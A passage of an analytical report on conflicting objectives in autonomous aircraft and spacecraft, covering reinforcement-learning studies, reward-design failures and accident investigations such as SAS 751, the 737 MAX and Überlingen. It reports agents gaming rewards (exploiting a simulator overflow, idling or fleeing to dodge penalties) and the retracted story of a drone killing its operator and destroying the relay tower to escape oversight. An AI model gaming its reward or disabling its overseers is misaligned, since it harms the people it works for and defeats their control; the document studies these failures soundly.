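| A faster | Learned + rules | 0.006 | 6.58 / 7.60 |
| Equal | Rules + rules | 0.53 | 5.05 / 5.05 |
| Equal | Learned + learned | 0.30 | 7.42 / 7.54 |
| Equal | Learned + rules | 0.14 | 5.46 / 5.02 |

Two learned policies were clearly safer together than two rule-based ones, with 71% fewer near collisions when fleet A was faster and 43% fewer when the drones were equal. However, missions took about 25% longer in the first case and almost 50% longer in the second. The learned policies had nearly eliminated conflicts within each fleet, and most of the remaining conflicts were between fleets. With equal drones, 0.26 of the 0.30 near collisions per run involved one drone from each company.

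The safest pairing was a learned policy with a rule-based one. Sharifi and colleagues call it less efficient than two learned policies because its average reward was lower, which they attribute to the rule-based drones' wasteful speed changes. But both fleets took less time with this pairing. In both halves of the table, two learned policies earned a higher average reward despite being slower and having more near collisions. Presumably the many small penalties for speed changes and for flying within 500 metres outweighed the rare large ones.

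Sharifi and colleagues also conclude that the outcome is biased against the company with weaker drones. The mission times are weak evidence for this. At top speed, the 10.33-kilometre route takes the faster drone 3.8 minutes and the slower one 5.7 minutes, a gap of 1.9 minutes even without other traffic. The gap between the two learned fleets was 1.7 minutes. The runs with equal drones are more informative, because the learning fleet still needed 9% more time than the rule-based fleet in the same airspace. The rule-based policy stayed fixed during training, so only the learning fleet could adapt, and it may have learned to give way.

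### One policy for every aircraft

If all aircraft run the same policy, rival software is no longer a problem, but designers still have to balance safety against speed. In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, with nearby aircraft as its inputs instead of words. Each aircraft receives its own reward, and the shared policy is trained to maximize the average reward across all aircraft. An aircraft earns points for flying close to its desired speed while no conflict is predicted. Once a conflict is predicted, it is penalized instead, by up to 100 points for coming within 500 feet of another aircraft.

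Aziz and Wei trained the policy on two crossing routes and tested it on three layouts not used in training. They compared networks with one, two and three processing layers. Averaged over training and test layouts, the one-layer network had 0.002 near collisions per run and kept aircraft within 10 knots of their desired speed 70% of the time. The three-layer network kept them within that range 72% of the time but had 0.037 near collisions per run. The difference in near collisions was largest on a layout with a merge followed by a crossing. With more than ten aircraft present on that layout, the three-layer network had 0.177 near collisions per run and the one-layer network had none.

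Aziz and Wei suggest that the deeper networks may over-optimise the speed reward, which arrives almost constantly, while the conflict penalties are rarer and matter more. The agents would then be pursuing an easy part of their objective at the expense of the rest. They also suggest that larger networks needed more training than they got. The training scores support the second explanation, at least in part. If the reward as a whole had encouraged risk, the riskiest network should have scored highest, but it scored lowest, at 75 compared with 83 for the one-layer network, because it had not learned its reward as well.

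Even the one-layer network kept aircraft apart by changing their speed. On the same layout, aircraft were near their desired speed 84% of the time when no more than five were present and 55% of the time when there were more than ten. Separation was worse on random routes, where the total time that pairs of aircraft spent closer than the required five nautical miles averaged about 1,570 seconds per run, compared with 97 seconds on the merge-and-crossing layout. The simulation also removed any aircraft there that had lost separation and could slow to a stop, so the 1,570-second average probably understates the problem.

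In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) tested whether fixed-wing aircraft could organise themselves into narrow lanes without a central controller. Each aircraft again had its own reward, which added points for progressing through the corridor and reaching its goal, and deducted points for coming within 300 metres of another aircraft. The researchers trained the policy with three aircraft at a time and tested it with three, five and ten.

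The aircraft stayed inside the corridor boundaries at least 94% of the time in every setting, and none collided. They kept their spacing less consistently. In a single corridor, the share of time that aircraft spent too close together rose from 1% with three aircraft to 14% with ten, and the time for all of them to finish rose from 61 to 86 seconds. With two corridors in a row, the share of time spent too close together rose from 1% to 17%, and the share of aircraft that reached their goal within the time limit fell from 98% to 83%.

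Aloor and Balakrishnan treat the time aircraft spend too close together as time when another system would have to intervene, but they did not simulate those interventions. An aircraft that has to brake or turn for one neighbour may get in the way of the next, so the completion times with ten aircraft leave out a delay that would occur in real traffic. Curran and colleagues did simulate their scheduler, and their agents learned with its effects included.

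### Two agents on one spacecraft

The aircraft above all have to share space with others, but in orbit a conflict can also arise between agents that share a single vehicle. Photographing a piece of debris from many sides and building a 3D model of it helps prepare for its removal. Planning manoeuvres close to another object, however, can take a team of operators several days. In *Simulation Based Reward Function Validation for Multi-Agent On Orbit Inspection*, Quinn, Gopu and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated spacecraft to plan these manoeuvres themselves.

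Each spacecraft has two agents. The upper-level agent chooses the next point to fly to, when to take a photograph and when to end the inspection. The lower-level agent operates the thrusters. It has to reach the chosen point, use little fuel and stay at least 25 metres from the target and the other spacecraft.

These jobs conflict. An upper-level agent that scores only for photographs loses nothing by requesting a viewpoint on the far side of the target and then another back on the near side. The lower-level agent has to burn fuel to keep up, or save fuel and arrive late, and the photograph earns it nothing. Quinn and colleagues changed both rewards to bring the two agents together. They charged the upper-level agent for the fuel its partner used, and they paid the lower-level agent for photographs although it does not control the camera. In simplified form, the rewards became:

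upper level = 100 × (gain in image value) − 4 × fuel − small charge for time

lower level = 100 × (gain in image value) − 4 × fuel − distance from the chosen point − 5,000 if within 25 metres of another object − 500 if too far from the target

Both agents are now rewarded for good photographs and penalized for wasted fuel. Quinn and colleagues report no comparison with a team trained without the added terms, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

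A second adjustment concerned the three spacecraft as a team. If every spacecraft received only the team's score, one could do nothing and still collect points for the others' photographs. If each received only its own score, none would have a reason to avoid spoiling the others' work. Quinn and colleagues gave each spacecraft j an equal mixture of the two, which they found essential to discourage "laziness":

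r_j = ½ ΔV_team + ½ ΔV_j

Here ΔV is the change in image value since the last time step. Because the team's value is the sum over the three spacecraft, the reward can be written as r_j = ΔV_j + ½ ΔV_others. Each spacecraft gives full weight to its own gains and half weight to its effect on the others.

Penalizing a spacecraft for half the loss it causes another can be too weak to stop it from lowering the team's total. An image's value depends partly on the angle θ, in radians, between it and the nearest other image, through the factor 1 − e^(−6θ). Suppose the nearest other image to one spacecraft's photograph is 0.5 radians (29 degrees) away, and a second spacecraft takes a new one 0.1 radians (6 degrees) away. If all the other factors are perfect and no third image is affected, the new photograph is worth 0.45 and the old one drops from 0.95 to 0.45. The team loses 0.05, but the second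 spacecraft's reward rises by 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 because only half of the old photograph's drop is subtracted. A difference reward would have subtracted all of it. In practice the harm would be small, since operators can delete a redundant picture, and Quinn and colleagues kept this penalty only to make the spacecraft spread out.

The more serious failures came during training. So many actions were penalized that agents kept learning either to leave the area immediately, which ended the run and its penalties, or to do nothing. Both policies made sense under the reward but defeated the mission. Quinn and colleagues overcame this by starting with almost no fuel penalty and a fixed reward for staying in the area, then withdrawing that reward and raising the penalty. When they raised the penalty too quickly, the agents went back to using no fuel.

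Small changes in the settings greatly affected the final behaviour. With a fuel weight of 3, the spacecraft wandered back and forth over areas they had already covered. At 4, they flew efficient paths that used the natural relative motion of objects in nearby orbits. Slightly above 4, they drifted without steering. Requiring wider angles between photographs made them stop taking any. They also strongly preferred the sunlit side of the target, so Quinn and colleagues raised the value of pictures of the darker side, which have proved usable in real missions.

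Image value is itself a stand-in for what the mission needs, which is a good 3D model. To check it, Quinn and colleagues replayed the trained agents' flights in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which produces realistic pictures, and placed a camera wherever an agent had taken a photograph. They fed the pictures to two reconstruction programs. COLMAP, which matches features between photographs, produced clean surfaces but left out many parts that the spacecraft had photographed. Instant-NGP, which uses a neural network, produced a fuzzier, more complete model that still lacked part of the target's body. The replay tested whether the reward led to useful pictures, but it did not test the flying because the camera positions came from the first simulation.

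Rewarding the quality of the reconstruction directly would remove the need for a stand-in reward, but Quinn and colleagues did not have the computing resources to do this. They also suggest replacing the lower-level agent with a conventional controller, which would remove one of the two learned objectives and perhaps most of the conflict between them.

### A faulty simulator and an imaginary one

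Even a sensible reward can go wrong if the simulator miscalculates it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes compiled by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes a 1997 experiment in which the software engineer R. Feldt tried to evolve a program to bring landing aircraft to a stop. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program sets the brake pressure on the drums. A computer generated many such programs, scored them in a simulator, and bred new ones from the best.

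Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. The programs were producing forces too large for the computer's memory to hold, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and gave a perfect score. The search had found an error in the measurement faster than it could have found a good way to brake. The objective itself was sound, since a pilot would want low stress.

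Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, describes a system for runways, while the later anecdote puts it on an aircraft carrier. The 1998 paper also reports more believable results. Its 80 evolved programs failed on average in 13% of 10,000 test landings, and the best failed in 4%. Feldt warns that the evaluation environment must be free of errors because it judges every program, which makes it a single point of failure. An error-free simulator can still be incomplete. This one left out the inertia of the hydraulics and the stretch in the tape, so a program that passed every test could still have braked badly on a real runway.

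In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a much better-known story, which involved no simulator, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In the story, a drone had orders to destroy missile sites, but a human operator had the final say over each attack, as Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator* recounts. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator for getting in the way of its objective. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes him as saying that the trainers then took away points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that relayed the operator's orders.

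The simulation Hamilton described never took place. On 2 June the society added a correction to its website, saying that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces the correction. The story therefore provides no evidence about what trained drones do. Even in a simulator, a drone could attack the tower only if someone had modelled the tower, made it destructible, and made its loss cut off the operator's commands.

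*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment that supports the story's more modest point, that fixing a reward one loophole at a time may not work. A researcher named Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. Krcah first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored them by how high their lowest block rose, and the new winners were long poles with heavy heads, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

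### From simulation to flight

A simulator can replay identical traffic with a different reward or with one aircraft removed, which no flight test can do, so comparisons between rewards are this research's strongest results. Simulation is also good at exposing bad objectives. If a spacecraft sits idle because the penalty for using fuel exceeds the reward for taking photographs, a more accurate physics model will not help unless it changes that balance.

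Good results transfer less reliably to real aircraft and spacecraft, because they depend on what the simulator left out. Aziz and Wei assume accurate position reports and error-free communication. Aloor and Balakrishnan's aircraft fly in two dimensions and disappear when they reach their goals. Sharifi and colleagues remove both drones after a near collision, which clears the way for the drones behind them. Quinn and colleagues' spacecraft never have to turn, although a real one would have to point its camera, and their mass stays the same as they burn fuel.

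The failure rates are also far from what aviation would need. In Sharifi and colleagues' safest pairing, 20 drones flew for about seven minutes each, or 2.4 flight hours per run, with an average of 0.006 near collisions per run, or about one every 400 flight hours. The routes were deliberately crowded, so this rate does not predict the rate for deliveries over Dallas. Still, a few hundred or a few thousand runs cannot establish a very low rate. If an agent completes 1,000 independent runs without a near collision, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 runs, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one per million flight hours would take about three million hours without a failure.

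Computers can simulate that many hours, and methods such as adaptive stress testing save time by steering the simulation towards failures. The resulting figure would apply only to the simulated traffic, which is one reason engineers also fly learned controllers on real vehicles.

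## Aircraft accidents in which an automatic function worked against the flight

Airliners have had automatic functions for decades, and after a crash investigators can often work out from the flight recorders what each function did, second by second. Engineers wrote the functions in the accidents below as fixed rules, and regulators approved them. None of the functions had learned by trial and error, and each followed its rules on the day of the accident.

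### Stockholm, 1991: more throttle for a surging engine

Some airlines cut engine thrust shortly after take-off to reduce noise on the ground. If one engine then fails, the other may not be producing enough thrust to stop the aircraft descending. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81* explains that manufacturers developed automatic thrust restoration (ATR) to return the working engine to its earlier thrust without adding to the pilots' workload. After 1983, McDonnell Douglas fitted its version as standard, even for airlines such as Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) that did not make these cutbacks.

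On 27 December 1991 SAS flight 751 left Stockholm with 129 people on board. De-icing had failed to remove clear ice from the wings, and at lift-off some of it broke away, entered the two rear-mounted engines and bent their fan blades. Twenty-five seconds into the flight the right engine began to surge, meaning that airflow through its compressor kept breaking down. People on board felt jerks like repeated heavy braking. Pilots normally stop a surge by pulling the throttle back.

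The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993) explains why the throttles moved forward on this flight. Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR) could not detect a failed engine directly, so it inferred one from two differences between the engines. Their pressure ratios (outlet pressure divided by inlet pressure, a measure of thrust) had to differ by at least 0.25, and their fan speeds by at least 7 percentage points. At the first surge, the pressure ratios were 1.943 and 1.657, a difference of 0.286, and the fan speeds were 97.9% and 78.5%, a difference of 19.4 points, so both conditions were met. One second later, the automatic throttle switched from a mode that holds the levers still to one that advances them toward the higher thrust pilots use to abandon a landing.

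The automatic throttle always moved both levers together, so the surging engine received more fuel along with the other one. It kept advancing the levers because the target pressure ratio rose as the aircraft climbed, and because the damaged fans produced less pressure than usual at any given throttle setting, so reaching the target took more throttle.

The captain pulled the right lever back by about 10% of its travel, but ATR had already moved it 7% forward, so it ended up only 3% behind its original position. It began to advance again when he let go. The left lever went from 65% at the start of the climb to 89%, at which point the left engine began to surge too. Both engines broke up within two seconds of each other, less than 80 seconds into the flight and about 3,200 feet up. Just before the left engine failed, a second function, designed to add fuel to both engines whenever one of them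 lost power, had probably activated.

The crew glided down through cloud towards a field. Trees tore off most of the right wing, and the fuselage broke into three pieces, but everyone survived.

The Board of Accident Investigation attributed the accident mainly to SAS's inadequate routines for finding and removing clear ice. It also found that SAS's failure to train the pilots to recognise and stop surges had contributed, as had ATR's increasing the power without their knowledge. Nobody at SAS knew ATR existed. It had no warning light of its own, and the flight manual described it under a heading about noise abatement, a procedure that SAS did not use.

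ATR's readings were accurate, so better sensors would not have changed what it did. Its rules also had no category for a surging engine, so there was no way to tell it that the engines were surging. The fault lay in its objective. A target pressure ratio is usually a good stand-in for keeping the aircraft climbing, but it became a poor one once extra throttle was destroying the engines that produced the thrust. The case also fits the second source of misalignment, a wrong picture of the situation, because ATR was designed to undo a thrust cutback and this crew had not made one.

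After the accident the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, so that the first step for a surge during take-off is now to disconnect the automatic throttle. The Board also wanted a way to switch ATR off, but it could not establish whether the captain's movement of the lever would have stopped the surging if ATR had not counteracted it.

### Amsterdam, 2009: landing at 1,950 feet

An autopilot and an autothrottle commonly share the work of flying an airliner down to a runway. The autopilot raises or lowers the nose to stay on the glide path, a radio beam that slopes down to the runway. The autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold the right speed, then closes the throttles just above the runway so that the aircraft settles onto its wheels. On the Boeing 737-800, the mode that closes the throttles normally engages below 27 feet, according to FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled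 as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut*.

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a reading of −8 feet. AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say* reports that the aircraft was about 1,950 feet up. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle then reduced thrust as if the aircraft were in the last phase of landing.

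The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was working, and continued to hold the glide path. With the engines at idle, it could do this only by continuing to raise the nose, which slowed the aircraft until its wings stalled. The aircraft was too low for the crew to recover, and it crashed short of the runway, killing nine people. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) describes the autothrottle and the autopilot as having diverged.

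Three pilots were in the cockpit: a captain who was also instructing, a first officer gaining experience of the route, and a safety pilot observing. They did not notice the change of mode, partly because the aircraft had lined up with the runway late, only 5.5 nautical miles out, and had to descend to reach the glide path from above. Pilots expect low thrust during such a descent, so at first nothing looked wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation summarises the Dutch findings as a convergence of circumstances. Controllers had brought the aircraft in high and close, the altimeter had failed, and the crew had not followed procedures that required them to abandon the approach.

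With a correct height reading, the autothrottle would have kept the speed up, so the main source of misalignment was a *wrong picture* of the phase of flight. But a wrong reading does not by itself make an aircraft stall. The autopilot's task of holding the glide path depended on something else maintaining speed, and no automatic function was doing so once the autothrottle had switched to its landing mode. Staying on the path now competed with staying fast enough to fly, and no rule made the autopilot leave the path to protect the speed. This *unsettled conflict* would have been just as dangerous if the engines had been at idle for some other reason.

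The designers had relied on the pilots to resolve that conflict. James Albright, who writes about accidents for other pilots, says Boeing knew a faulty altimeter could trigger the landing mode in flight but reasoned that the cockpit had more than enough warnings to alert a crew. He nevertheless thinks the Dutch investigators were too easy on this crew, treating them "as if they were bystanders" (Albright, 2016, *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951*).

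### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: one sensor and a repeated command

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, explains that Boeing designed it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was pointing too high. When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too large, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

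That sensor was already giving false readings before Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). MCAS therefore pushed the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS would act again five seconds after they released the switch if the reading was still high. Flight recorder data showed MCAS doing this repeatedly, according to DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy*. Near the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with a force of 103 pounds, according to the online summary *Lion Air Flight 610*, which cites the final report. The aircraft dived into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

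On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. One of its angle sensors had failed and MCAS had again pushed the nose down. All 157 people on board died.

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors for the first crash (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). They criticised both the reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumption that pilots would immediately recognise a malfunction and correct it without unusual skill or strength. The pilots had little chance of doing so, because nobody had told them how to respond quickly if MCAS malfunctioned (Karmini and Mason, 2019, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*).

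Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, also attributed the accident to MCAS's repeated commands. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was a cause but thought the crew could have recovered the aircraft with the procedures they had. It argued that a bird had probably struck the sensor, whereas the Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault.

MCAS would not have activated on either flight if it had received the true angle of attack, so the first source of misalignment is again *wrong information*. The wrong reading explains why MCAS acted once, but not why it could keep acting against two pilots who were plainly trying to raise the nose. Their resistance was evidence that the reading was wrong, but MCAS's rules did not take it into account. The rule on priority let the pilots override MCAS for only five seconds at a time, although the conflict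 needed a lasting resolution.

Boeing (2019) described its redesign of MCAS on the day the Indonesian report came out. MCAS would compare both sensors and act only if they agreed. It would activate only once in response to a false reading, and the pilots would always be able to overpower it with the control column. The comparison makes MCAS less likely to act on wrong information, and the other two changes limit what it can do if that happens. AIAA's definition of an autonomous system requires "bounded authority", and the original bounds were very wide for a function meant to preserve the familiar feel of an aircraft.

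An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined how MCAS had passed certification. It found in October 2019 that the documents sent to the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Engineers had assessed pieces of it, a method poorly suited to identifying how a function affects the systems around it.

### Überlingen, 2002: two sound instructions

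The last case involves a controller on the ground and two copies of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers and ground radar. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the distance to each from how long the reply takes. A directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the altitude. TCAS uses this information to project each aircraft's path and recalculates the time until closest approach every second.

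At cruising altitude, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before the closest approach. If the aircraft are still on course to pass too close at 35 seconds, it issues an instruction, which is always vertical. TCAS avoids instructions that would make the two paths cross, so the lower aircraft normally descends and the higher one climbs. The two units also exchange their choices by radio so that they do not send both aircraft the same way. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on the aircraft's identification codes makes one of them reverse.

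The pilots have to carry out the instruction because TCAS, unlike automatic ground collision avoidance on some fighter aircraft, does not take over the controls. They should react within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, TCAS can increase the instructed rate to 2,500 feet per minute.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both were at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. The sequence below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau.

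| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew begin to descend. At the same moment, TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
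| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

Either plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. Under the controller's plan, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. Had the Boeing stayed at its original altitude, the Tupolev would have passed 1,110 feet below it, slightly more than the required 1,000 feet. Under the TCAS plan, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. They collided because the Tupolev followed the controller's plan and the Boeing followed the TCAS plan, so both descended, much as in the earlier two-route example.

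The BFU found no evidence that TCAS malfunctioned on either aircraft. TCAS can reverse its instructions during an encounter, and a reversal might have saved these aircraft, but the conditions for one are strict. At least nine seconds must have passed since the first instruction and at least four must remain. The reversed manoeuvre must be predicted to produce a wider gap, and the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing did not meet these conditions because they were descending at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart. The designers had made the conditions strict because frequent reversals would have reduced pilots' trust in TCAS. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, uses computer optimisation to make such trade-offs.

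The Tupolev's crew had been watching the other aircraft on their display and discussing it. When TCAS instructed them to climb, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out the instruction. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot mentioned the TCAS instruction again shortly before the collision.

Their manuals were unclear about whether to follow the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's operations manual described following controllers' instructions correctly as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. International Civil Aviation Organization rules left the choice of manoeuvre to the pilot's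 best judgment.

The controller could not see what TCAS had instructed, because the equipment did not send that information to the ground. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had shut down the main telephone lines, and controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own system had warned them of the conflict two minutes before the collision, tried eleven times to call him. When he repeated his instruction to descend, he also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was actually ahead and to the left.

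The BFU gave two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS instruction. It also named systemic causes, including contradictory rules about TCAS and the staffing at Zurich.

This is the clearest example of an *unsettled conflict*. The controller and TCAS had the same aim and sound ways to achieve it, but nobody had established worldwide which of them took priority. Wrong information also contributed, because the controller did not know about the TCAS instructions. TCAS could have kept the Boeing level or sent it up if it had received information that the Tupolev would continue to descend. But no sensor could have supplied that information when TCAS issued its first instruction, because the Tupolev's crew had not yet decided how to respond. Only a firm rule could have made their decision predictable. The BFU recommended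 requiring pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, and sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

### A new name for old failures?

A sceptic could describe all these accidents without mentioning objectives. The Amsterdam crash and the two MAX crashes began with sensor faults, the crew at Überlingen made an error, and ATR came from a poor requirement. Engineers have long studied such failures, so calling them misalignment may only rename them.

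This is largely right as a claim about causes. Misalignment is not an additional event that the investigators overlooked. The label "poor requirement" can cover any case in which a function does what its designers specified and harms the flight. Comparing objectives is worthwhile only if it leads engineers to a remedy they would not have found using the familiar label.

| Accident | Familiar label and its usual remedy | Remedy from comparing objectives |
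|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | Crew error: train pilots to stop a surge | Keep ATR from adding throttle to a surging engine |
| Amsterdam | Sensor fault: reject impossible heights | Make the autopilot leave the glide path before the aircraft gets too slow |
| 737 MAX | Sensor fault: compare both sensors | Limit how often and how far MCAS can act against the pilots |
| Überlingen | Crew error: train pilots to follow TCAS | Settle which instruction takes priority and show controllers what TCAS has issued |

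The remedies for a sensor fault prevent only some wrong readings from causing an accident. Comparing two sensors does not help if both are wrong, and rejecting impossible heights does not help if the altimeter shows a false but believable one. The remedies on the right limit the harm whatever caused the wrong reading, but they have drawbacks. An autopilot that leaves the glide path near the ground could create a new danger, and a weaker MCAS might not do the job Boeing introduced it to do.

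Whether a crew made an error depends on what it should have done, which is not always clear. At Überlingen, controllers' instructions were in principle binding, but the manual forbade manoeuvring against TCAS, so the Tupolev's crew could not obey both. Training crews to follow TCAS makes sense only after someone has decided that it takes priority over controllers.

The label fits the Stockholm accident better, and the NTSB argued for it in a letter that the Swedish report reproduces. The NTSB pointed out that the pilots' manual covered surges and that the first officer had recognised one, as had two off-duty SAS pilots in the cabin. Following the emergency checklist would have switched ATR off and reduced the damage, so the NTSB wanted the crew's response listed as a contributory cause. The Board of Accident Investigation had tried the procedure in a simulator and found that reaching the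 first action on the checklist took about as long as the engines had lasted.

These positions are compatible. A quicker crew might have saved the engines, and ATR would have worked against any crew that reduced the throttle without disconnecting it. Training makes pilots more likely to overcome such a function, but it does not justify a design that counteracts their inputs.

"Poor requirement" is the hardest label to improve on, but people tend to apply it after an accident, when they already know which requirement was poor. Engineers who compare objectives can ask during design whether the flight could ever need the opposite of what a function will command. ATR increases power, and the NTSB called reducing power the "classic" response to a surge. The conflict could therefore have been identified long before 1991, yet according to the Swedish report, the FAA did not foresee a surge activating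 ATR when it approved the function. Engineers need a systematic way to look for such conditions, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method, is one attempt to provide it.

Comparing objectives doesn't help explain the other causes of these accidents, and recommending fixes for them doesn't require a theory of agents. SAS needed better checks for ice, the repair shop needed to calibrate a sensor correctly, and Zurich needed a second controller at work. Each of these measures would probably have prevented an accident.

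The idea of misalignment can also be stretched too far. A broken sensor can be redescribed as an objective that trusts its sensor too much, and if every failure is treated this way, the word no longer distinguishes one kind of failure from another. Asking what the function would have done with correct information guards against this. In Amsterdam and in both MAX crashes, the first harmful command came from a false reading, so an account of these accidents should begin there. Comparing objectives then helps explain how other parts of the aircraft caused a false reading to end in a crash.

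### Hindsight, selection and the missing flights

Investigators can see the critical moments in an accident more easily because they know the outcome. The BFU calculated that the Zurich controller needed to order the descent by 21:33:49 to keep the aircraft properly separated, exactly one minute before he did. At the time, he was trying to arrange another aircraft's landing through a telephone system that did not work, and nothing showed him that this minute was critical. The danger in ATR is just as easy to see now, but designers in the early 1980s had to identify it among every other combination of faults and functions.

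Official reports also start from an accident or a near miss, so they leave out the flights on which the function helped. The Swedish report does not count how often ATR restored thrust when a crew needed it, and the BFU's report does not estimate how many collisions TCAS has prevented. Without such figures, these cases cannot show whether either function makes an aircraft safer. This section also includes only accidents that an automatic function made worse, so they are not a representative sample of how such functions perform.

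The altimeter on the aircraft that crashed at Amsterdam had malfunctioned in the same way twice in the previous eight landings, according to DW's *Authorities Cite Faulty Altimeter as Cause of Amsterdam Plane Crash*. Neither of those flights crashed, so the false reading alone was evidently not enough to cause the accident. The late approach, which hid the loss of thrust, and the crew's failure to notice the falling speed must also have mattered. Eight landings by one aircraft are far too few to show how often such a fault would end in a crash.

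Investigators use judgment in choosing which causes to name, and they can come under pressure. The encyclopedia article *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951* cites a 2020 investigation in which *The New York Times* claimed that the Dutch report left out or played down criticism of Boeing after the company and American officials objected. Albright complained of almost the opposite, that the report blamed Boeing and was too lenient on the crew. A count of reports that name "automation" or "crew error" would therefore partly reflect the investigators' views.

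The recorded data are more dependable than the lists of causes. The NTSB and the Swedish investigators disagreed about how much the crew of SAS 751 contributed to the accident, but the NTSB's letter did not dispute the recorder evidence that Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR) had moved the throttles forward.

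## Spacecraft incidents and conflicts in orbit

Spacecraft often have nobody on board to counteract an automatic function, as an airline crew can try to do, and controllers on the ground can intervene only while they have a radio link. The public evidence is also more limited than it is for airliners. For the incidents below, it consists mostly of press statements, interviews and the summary of one official review, with nothing comparable to the second-by-second data in the Swedish and German accident reports.

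### Nauka, 2021: two control systems on one station

Nauka, a 20-tonne Russian laboratory module, docked with the International Space Station on 29 July 2021 after an eight-day flight under its own power. It attached to Zvezda, an older Russian module whose thrusters can control the station's *attitude*, or orientation. Two cosmonauts were still connecting Nauka to the station's computers when Nauka's thrusters began to fire, as if to pull it away from the station.

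CBS News' *New Russian lab's thrusters briefly knock space station out of orientation* (2021) and SpaceNews give most of the times below.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 | Nauka docks |
| 12:34 | Nauka's thrusters start firing |
| 12:42 | The station loses control of its attitude |
| 12:49 to 12:54 | Nauka's thrusters stop (accounts differ) |
| 13:29 | The station regains control of its attitude |
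| About 13:45 | The station passes over Russian ground stations |

Four heavy gyroscopes normally hold the station steady, but they were too weak to resist the thrusters. Zvezda's thrusters took over and pushed the other way, and a few minutes later a Progress cargo ship docked to Zvezda began pushing too. Mission control in Houston told the crew that the modules were in "a little bit of a tug of war".

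*Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021) reproduces tweets in which Zebulon Scoville, the flight director on duty, called the contest between Nauka's thrusters and the station's a "force fight" to which the station had brought "a knife". A thruster's turning effect is its force multiplied by the distance between its line of thrust and the centre of mass, and Nauka's thrusters had the greater effect. Switching to the Progress's thrusters gave the station more force and better leverage.

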